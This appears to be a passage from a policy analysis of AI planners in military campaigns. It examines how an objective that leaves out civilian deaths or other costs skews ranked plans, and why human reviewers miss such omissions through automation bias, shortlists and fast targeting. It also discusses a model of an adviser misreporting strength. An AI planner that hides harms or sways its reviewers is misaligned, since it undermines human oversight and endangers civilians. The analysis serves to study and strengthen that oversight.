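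On this evidence, the objective and its accompanying rules are the most likely cause of large changes in one model's behaviour, while training is the most likely cause of differences between models given the same task. An objective that rewards only victory gives a model no reason to hold back, so how much restraint remains depends on its training. For a military buyer, a model's good record on open-ended questions is therefore weak evidence of how it will plan once it has a mission.

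### Adding or removing a cost

A direct test of omission would describe the same war and change only which costs the prompt mentions. Chupilkin's experiments vary the size of each cost but always list it. Jensen and colleagues add sentences to some scenarios, but these emphasise the cost of losing rather than the cost of fighting. One pair of sentences described the crisis as a threat to the state's survival and a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. With these sentences, DeepSeek chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 8.3 percentage points more often, GPT-5.2 4.2 points and GLM 4.1 points. The other five models showed no significant change.

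The war game by Lamparth and colleagues came closer, since GPT-3.5 became more aggressive when the briefing put American lives first. This may be because firing first looks safest when only one side's lives count. But the briefing added several priorities at once, so it is unclear which one caused the change.

Deleting the line about civilian deaths from Chupilkin's first experiment would directly test how a model treats an omitted cost. GPT-4o-mini's average score was about 37.7 when the line gave the low figure and 32.1 when it gave the high one. If the model guessed a plausible figure when the line was missing, its average should fall between the two. An average of 37.7 or more would suggest that it treated a missing forecast as few deaths or none.

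The test would also need a version whose briefing leaves out all cost forecasts. A briefing that forecasts soldiers' deaths and economic damage but not civilian deaths may imply that civilians don't matter, whereas one with no forecasts might prompt the model to think of the costs itself. Testers would have to avoid hinting at the test's purpose, since the sentence about alignment moved the newer models' scores by 13 points, more than twice as much as the civilian deaths line moved GPT-4o-mini's. They would also have to repeat each question many times, because when Jensen and colleagues asked models the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases.

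## Would people reviewing the plans notice a missing cost?

Even if an armed force requires developers to list every cost, an AI planner may enter service with one missing. The last people who can catch the omission are the reviewers who must approve, change or reject its plans. They can notice either that a plan is bad or that the comparison behind it lacked a criterion. An officer who reads that a plan would kill thousands of people for a minor port can object without knowing anything about the planner. It is harder to notice that the plans were never compared on civilian deaths, because the officer would have to examine the objective and the options that the planner ranked lower.

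A plan can be acceptable and still be worse than an alternative. In the port example, the assault scores 30 under the state's full objective, so a reviewer who saw only the assault could reasonably think it worth doing. The reviewer would notice the fault only by comparing the assault with the encirclement, which scores 45.

Reviewers who see only the top of a ranking may never make that comparison. Suppose a planner ranks 100 plans by their chance of success and shows a commander the best three. If the number of deaths were unrelated to the chance of success, the least deadly plan would have a 3 per cent chance of making the shortlist. If deadlier plans tend to be more likely to succeed, as in the earlier bombardment example, its chance is lower.

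### Noticing what is missing

Psychologists have tested how well people notice gaps in a list that looks complete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each group was the cause. The full diagram had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and vandalism, plus one for all other problems. People who saw it attributed about 8 per cent of failures to "all other problems".

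Another group saw a diagram that left out the starting system, ignition and vandalism. People with the full diagram had blamed those three for 39 per cent of failures, so the group with the shorter diagram should have put about 47 per cent under "all other problems", but they put 14 per cent there. Fischhoff and colleagues found that experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to what the diagram left out.

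Later experiments produced the same effect. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, found that people did not fully account for the missing causes in the "all other" branch. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not adjust completely.

A table that compares plans on success, fuel and friendly losses is like the shortened diagram, and staff officers are like the mechanics. The officers' knowledge should help them notice missing costs, but probably not all of them. The comparison is loose, because these experiments asked people to estimate frequencies rather than to decide what matters, and a military staff has more time and more people.

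In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested something closer to a reviewer's task. They asked 62 MBA students to list every objective relevant to choosing a business school, a decision the students had already made. Each student then saw 28 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones and matched them with their own list. On average, the students ticked about 14 but had thought of only six of those unaided. Some 71 per cent had missed at least one of the five objectives they later ranked as most important.

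More time did not solve the problem. In another of the studies, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder during the week and encouragement to consult other people. They still listed fewer than half of the objectives they later ticked. They rated the ones they had missed 6.8 out of 9 for importance, against 7.4 for the ones they had listed. Bond and colleagues did not test whether the missing objectives led to worse decisions.

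They also describe a real case that resembles the work of a military staff. In the 1990s Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate, a maker of disc drives, about the aims of its new software company. The interviews included questions about customers, shareholders and society. Together the executives named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named only 14. All 12 mentioned something about the quality of the organisation. Only one mentioned being a good corporate citizen, the single objective that concerned society at large.

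If staff officers think in a similar way, they will readily name costs to their own force and seldom name costs to outsiders. Adding more officers would do little to get the costs to outsiders listed. Suppose five reviewers write separate lists. If each has a 36 per cent chance of naming a particular cost, all five will miss it about 11 per cent of the time. If each has a one-in-12 chance, all five will miss it 65 per cent of the time. A diplomat or an aid worker would probably add more to the list than a sixth officer would.

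### Relying on automated advice

A recommendation from a computer may also make reviewers search less. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this on 80 students in a simple flight simulator and published the study in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives the details. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them what to do, while the rest had only the instruments.

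The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. For six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed these instructions 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid was not. The aid still helped overall, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

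The students expected the aid to miss some events. They guessed that it announced 81 per cent of them, when it actually announced 94 per cent. So a reviewer who knows that a planner is fallible may still fail to look for what it leaves out. An omitted cost is most like the events the aid did not announce, because nothing in the plan prompts the reviewer to check for it.

Professionals make similar errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots of aircraft with electronic displays were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but had not received. A reviewer might likewise remember a casualty estimate that was never in the plan. Automation can also make it less effective to have several people check a decision. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes flight crews who received wrong automated cues. They made the mistake the cues suggested more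 often than crews with a paper checklist did, and they talked less with one another before deciding.

More recent experiments use military tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. The excess reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

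In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer and the participant could check the image, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases and the public in 9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases.

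The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the groups also differed in their exposure to AI. Horowitz says in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, the kind most relevant to a missing cost, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

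Soldiers may trust AI less than they trust people. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from an AI system than from human intelligence officers. The gap was largest for strikes with high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

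This is encouraging for harms that a planner reports. But the participants seem to have been cautious because they knew how much collateral damage to expect. A planner that leaves out civilian deaths would not give reviewers this reason for caution. Detailed explanations could then make matters worse if they led reviewers to trust an incomplete comparison.

In another experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried AI labels, which were sometimes wrong. The cadets apparently relied on their own judgment of the footage. Reviewers of a campaign plan cannot watch the battle beforehand, so they have less evidence to check the planner's advice against.

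None of these experiments had a language model argue for a campaign plan, so they are only indirect evidence about planners such as Thunderforge. There are reasons to expect people to defer more to a language model. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, worry about articulate recommendations that come with precise coordinates and ranked targets. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people over-rely on an aid more often when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reviewers may therefore check less carefully for the harms a planner ignores if it gets fuel and timing right every day.

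### What a recommendation reveals

Even an alert reviewer can infer only a limited amount from a recommendation. *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis 2021, preliminary draft) models a leader who relies on an intelligence agency that is keener on war than the leader is. The agency knows whether the state's forces are strong, middling or weak. It reports to the leader, who then makes a single demand of a rival. The rival also knows how strong the forces are, and either accepts the demand or fights.

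Suppose the two states are bargaining over $100 and war would cost each $20. Strong forces would win 70 per cent of the time, middling forces half the time and weak forces never. The rival would concede up to $90 to strong forces, $70 to middling forces and $20 to weak ones. The agency values a victory twice as highly as the leader does. When the forces are middling, the agency values war at 2 × $50 − $20 = $80, which is more than the $70 a settlement would bring, so it reports that the forces are strong, hoping that the leader will demand $90 and the rival will refuse. When the forces are weak, war would bring only losses, so the agency tells the truth.

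The leader can believe a report of weakness but cannot tell whether a report of strength is true. Suppose that when forces are not weak, they are strong three times out of four. Demanding $90 then brings the leader an average of 0.75 × $90 + 0.25 × $30 = $75, which is better than a safe $70, so the leader accepts a one-in-four risk of war. With an honest agency, the leader would average $85 and never fight. To keep the model simple, Davis assumes that a rival knows more about a state's forces than the state's own leader does, but acknowledges that this would rarely be true.

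A planner that only omits its own side's costs would have no reason to mislead the leader in this example. With middling forces, it would value war at $50 and the settlement at $70. It would behave like Davis's agency only if its objective rewarded military victory more than the same gain from a settlement, and if it chose its reports for their effect on the leader.

But a planner can leave a reviewer uninformed without misleading anyone, by recommending the same plan in different circumstances. Suppose the port's residents may have either stayed or mostly left. If they stayed, the assault would kill 400 civilians and the encirclement 50, as before. If most of them left, the assault would kill 40 and the encirclement 5. A planner that omits civilian deaths recommends the assault either way, so a reviewer can't tell from the recommendation whether most residents have left.

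If the two possibilities are equally likely, the assault scores 48 on average under the state's full objective and the encirclement about 47. A reviewer with no other information, who cared about civilians exactly as much as the state does, would approve the assault. A reviewer with a reliable estimate of deaths could approve the assault when the town was empty and the encirclement when it was not, and would average 55.5. Reviewers who are sceptical of the planner therefore still need information about civilian deaths.

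A recommendation against fighting is more informative than one in favor. If a planner that ignores deaths still advises against a war, counting the deaths would only strengthen the case against it, as long as the planner's other forecasts are sound. Reviewers also have an advantage over Davis's leader, because they can ask to read the planner's objective. This helps when the objective is a formula, but much less when the planner is a language model that learned in training how much weight to give different harms.

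### Which costs show up in a finished plan?

A reviewer is more likely to think of a cost if the plan contains some trace of it. The table ranks the five costs from most to least visible. The order is based on a judgement about what military plans usually cover, not on experiments.

| Cost | What a finished plan is likely to show | What it is likely to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Own casualties | Troop strengths, medical support, replacements | Lifelong care for the wounded |
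| Civilian harm | Estimates for particular strikes, lists of protected sites | The total for the campaign, deaths from ruined services |
| Economic damage | Munitions, fuel and transport | Debt, lost trade, damage to other countries |
| Reputational costs | Requests for foreign bases and overflight | Distrust in later crises |
| Domestic political costs | A call-up of reservists, the length of the campaign | Lost votes and seats |

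Reviewers are more likely to notice that a plan omits civilian harm than economic damage, because the laws of war require commanders to consider civilian harm before an attack. A legal adviser would find a strike plan incomplete without an estimate of civilian deaths, but few people would expect it to discuss the national debt.

Reviewers also bring their own concerns, as the former pilots did when they objected to RAND's bomber study. A minister may think about votes even if the plan never mentions them. Reviewers are most likely to miss costs that the plan omits and that don't affect any of them, such as deaths from a ruined water plant, hunger in a neighbouring country or distrust that a later government will face.

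### Time for review in the Iran campaign

Reviewers need time to notice a missing cost. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery describes a faster pace, with roughly 1,000 potential targets a day, strikes on most of them, and possibly less than four hours before the next strike. He adds that a human was still in the loop.

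Neither source gives the number of reviewers or the time they spent on each target. One person working without a break would have had 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. The real staff was certainly larger, but AI allows a small one. Kahn and colleagues write that before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

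If 20 people reviewed the Iranian targets in two equal shifts, each of 1,000 targets would get about 14 minutes of one person's attention. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book, *Project Maven*, for a rate of 5,000 targets a day. At that rate, each target would get about three minutes.

In fourteen minutes, a reviewer may be able to confirm that a building has a military use and check who lives nearby, but is unlikely to have time to ask whether the system that ranked the targets gives any weight to power cuts or the cost of rebuilding. Someone who reviews one target at a time also can't see the total harm, even if each decision is sound.

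Faster targeting can remove a restraint that no reviewer has the job of protecting. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, and armies have often left such targets alone because they could not hit them all. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany argue that such systems push armies towards the limit of what the law allows. A reviewer who asks only whether each strike is lawful would approve all the strikes on such targets, and nobody would ask whether the state needs to carry them out. Shereshevsky notes that the argument is theoretical, and that a hostile army might destroy as much without AI.

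American policy does not yet require anyone to fill this gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover systems that give commanders ranked courses of action. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry say it did not add matching capacity for evaluation or legal work.

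### Why reviewers might notice anyway

These figures concern individual targets in a war that had already begun. A trained staff, legal advisers and senior commanders normally review a campaign plan over a much longer period. American planners must also test whether the plan is acceptable, which the armed forces' joint planning doctrine defines as proportional, worth its cost, lawful, and supportable both militarily and politically. That definition touches on most of the five costs, so an officer who applied it seriously would have a good chance of noticing that an AI planner had ignored one.

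In practice the test may be narrower. The doctrine's instructions for testing a course of action start with an estimate of friendly losses in forces, time, position and opportunity, which doesn't include losses to foreign civilians or trading partners. The test also applies to each plan separately, so the assault on the port could pass even though the encirclement is better. A staff could also delegate the test to the AI planner, much as COA-GPT prompts its model to explain why its own plans are acceptable.

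Legal advisers are well placed to notice a missing estimate of civilian harm, because they cannot judge proportionality without one. If a plan is lawful, they are less likely to object that another lawful plan would kill fewer people. They also have no particular reason to check for estimates of lost trade or lost votes.

There is some evidence that trained planners can spot faults in a tidy recommendation. When Denzel and other planners at US Forces Japan asked language models to define the command's missions, every answer looked orderly but favoured one of the command's roles at the expense of the others. The planners noticed this because they could easily produce many versions and compare where each failed. They advised the commander to keep three separate roles instead of forcing them into a single scheme. However, they were working in peacetime and looking for such faults. A staff that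 received one polished plan during a crisis would find them harder to spot.

### Checks that could help

Reviewers could list the relevant costs before they see the plan. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) tested ways to help people produce fuller lists of objectives. People thought of more objectives, with no loss of quality, when researchers gave them the names of categories or warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. Sample objectives helped less, as did a challenge without the warning.

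Reviewers could each write a list alone, using the five costs as category names, and then combine their lists. That would take perhaps half an hour, which is practical for a campaign plan but not for each of 1,000 targets a day. Bond and colleagues did not study people who were about to receive a computer's recommendation, so there is no direct evidence that making the list first protects reviewers from being swayed by one. It seems likely to help, because they would write their lists before seeing which columns the planner's table includes.

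A separate cost estimate would give reviewers information that a recommendation lacks. In the example of the port whose residents may have left, a reliable estimate raised the average result from 48 to 55.5. The estimate should come from people who do not depend on the planner's simulator, because if the simulator leaves out civilians, an estimate based on it would miss the same harm as the plan and falsely reassure reviewers again.

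Reviewers may overlook a missing cost even when they have the right information. The students in Skitka's experiment had accurate instruments and often followed the aid anyway. Making reviewers accountable may not be enough either. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance. Pilots who felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A sensible precaution is to have reviewers read the cost estimate before the recommendation.

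The planner could also rank the plans again under different weights and report when the top plan changes. In the port example, it changes at about 0.057 points per death, so the assault is the better plan only for a state that would accept more than 1,750 civilian deaths to gain the port. A commander can judge that statement without understanding the formula.

Ranking the plans again works only if the planner has forecast the harm, and it has to include every plan considered, not just the shortlist. A staff could also misuse it by trying weights until its favourite plan came first. Denzel similarly advises staffs to show commanders several versions of a plan and the point at which each one fails. That advice comes from experience, and a fair test would compare it with ordinary review, using plans from which the testers had deliberately removed a cost.

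Finally, every list of plans could include the option not to act. In the earlier example of successive waves of bombardment, the three plans most likely to succeed score about −61, −221 and −540 under the state's full objective. Doing nothing scores zero, higher than all three, but a reviewer without that option might choose the plan that scores −61 as the best available. In Carpenter and Montgomery's survey, most participants looked beyond the two original options once they could answer in their own words, which offers some support for this idea.

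A planner that scores only mission success will always rank inaction last, so reviewers would need to see inaction scored by a fuller measure that also counts the harms of doing nothing. If doing nothing would lose the state an ally worth 70 points, the plan that scores −61 would become the best on the shortlist, though still far worse than the two least deadly plans, which the planner had left off.
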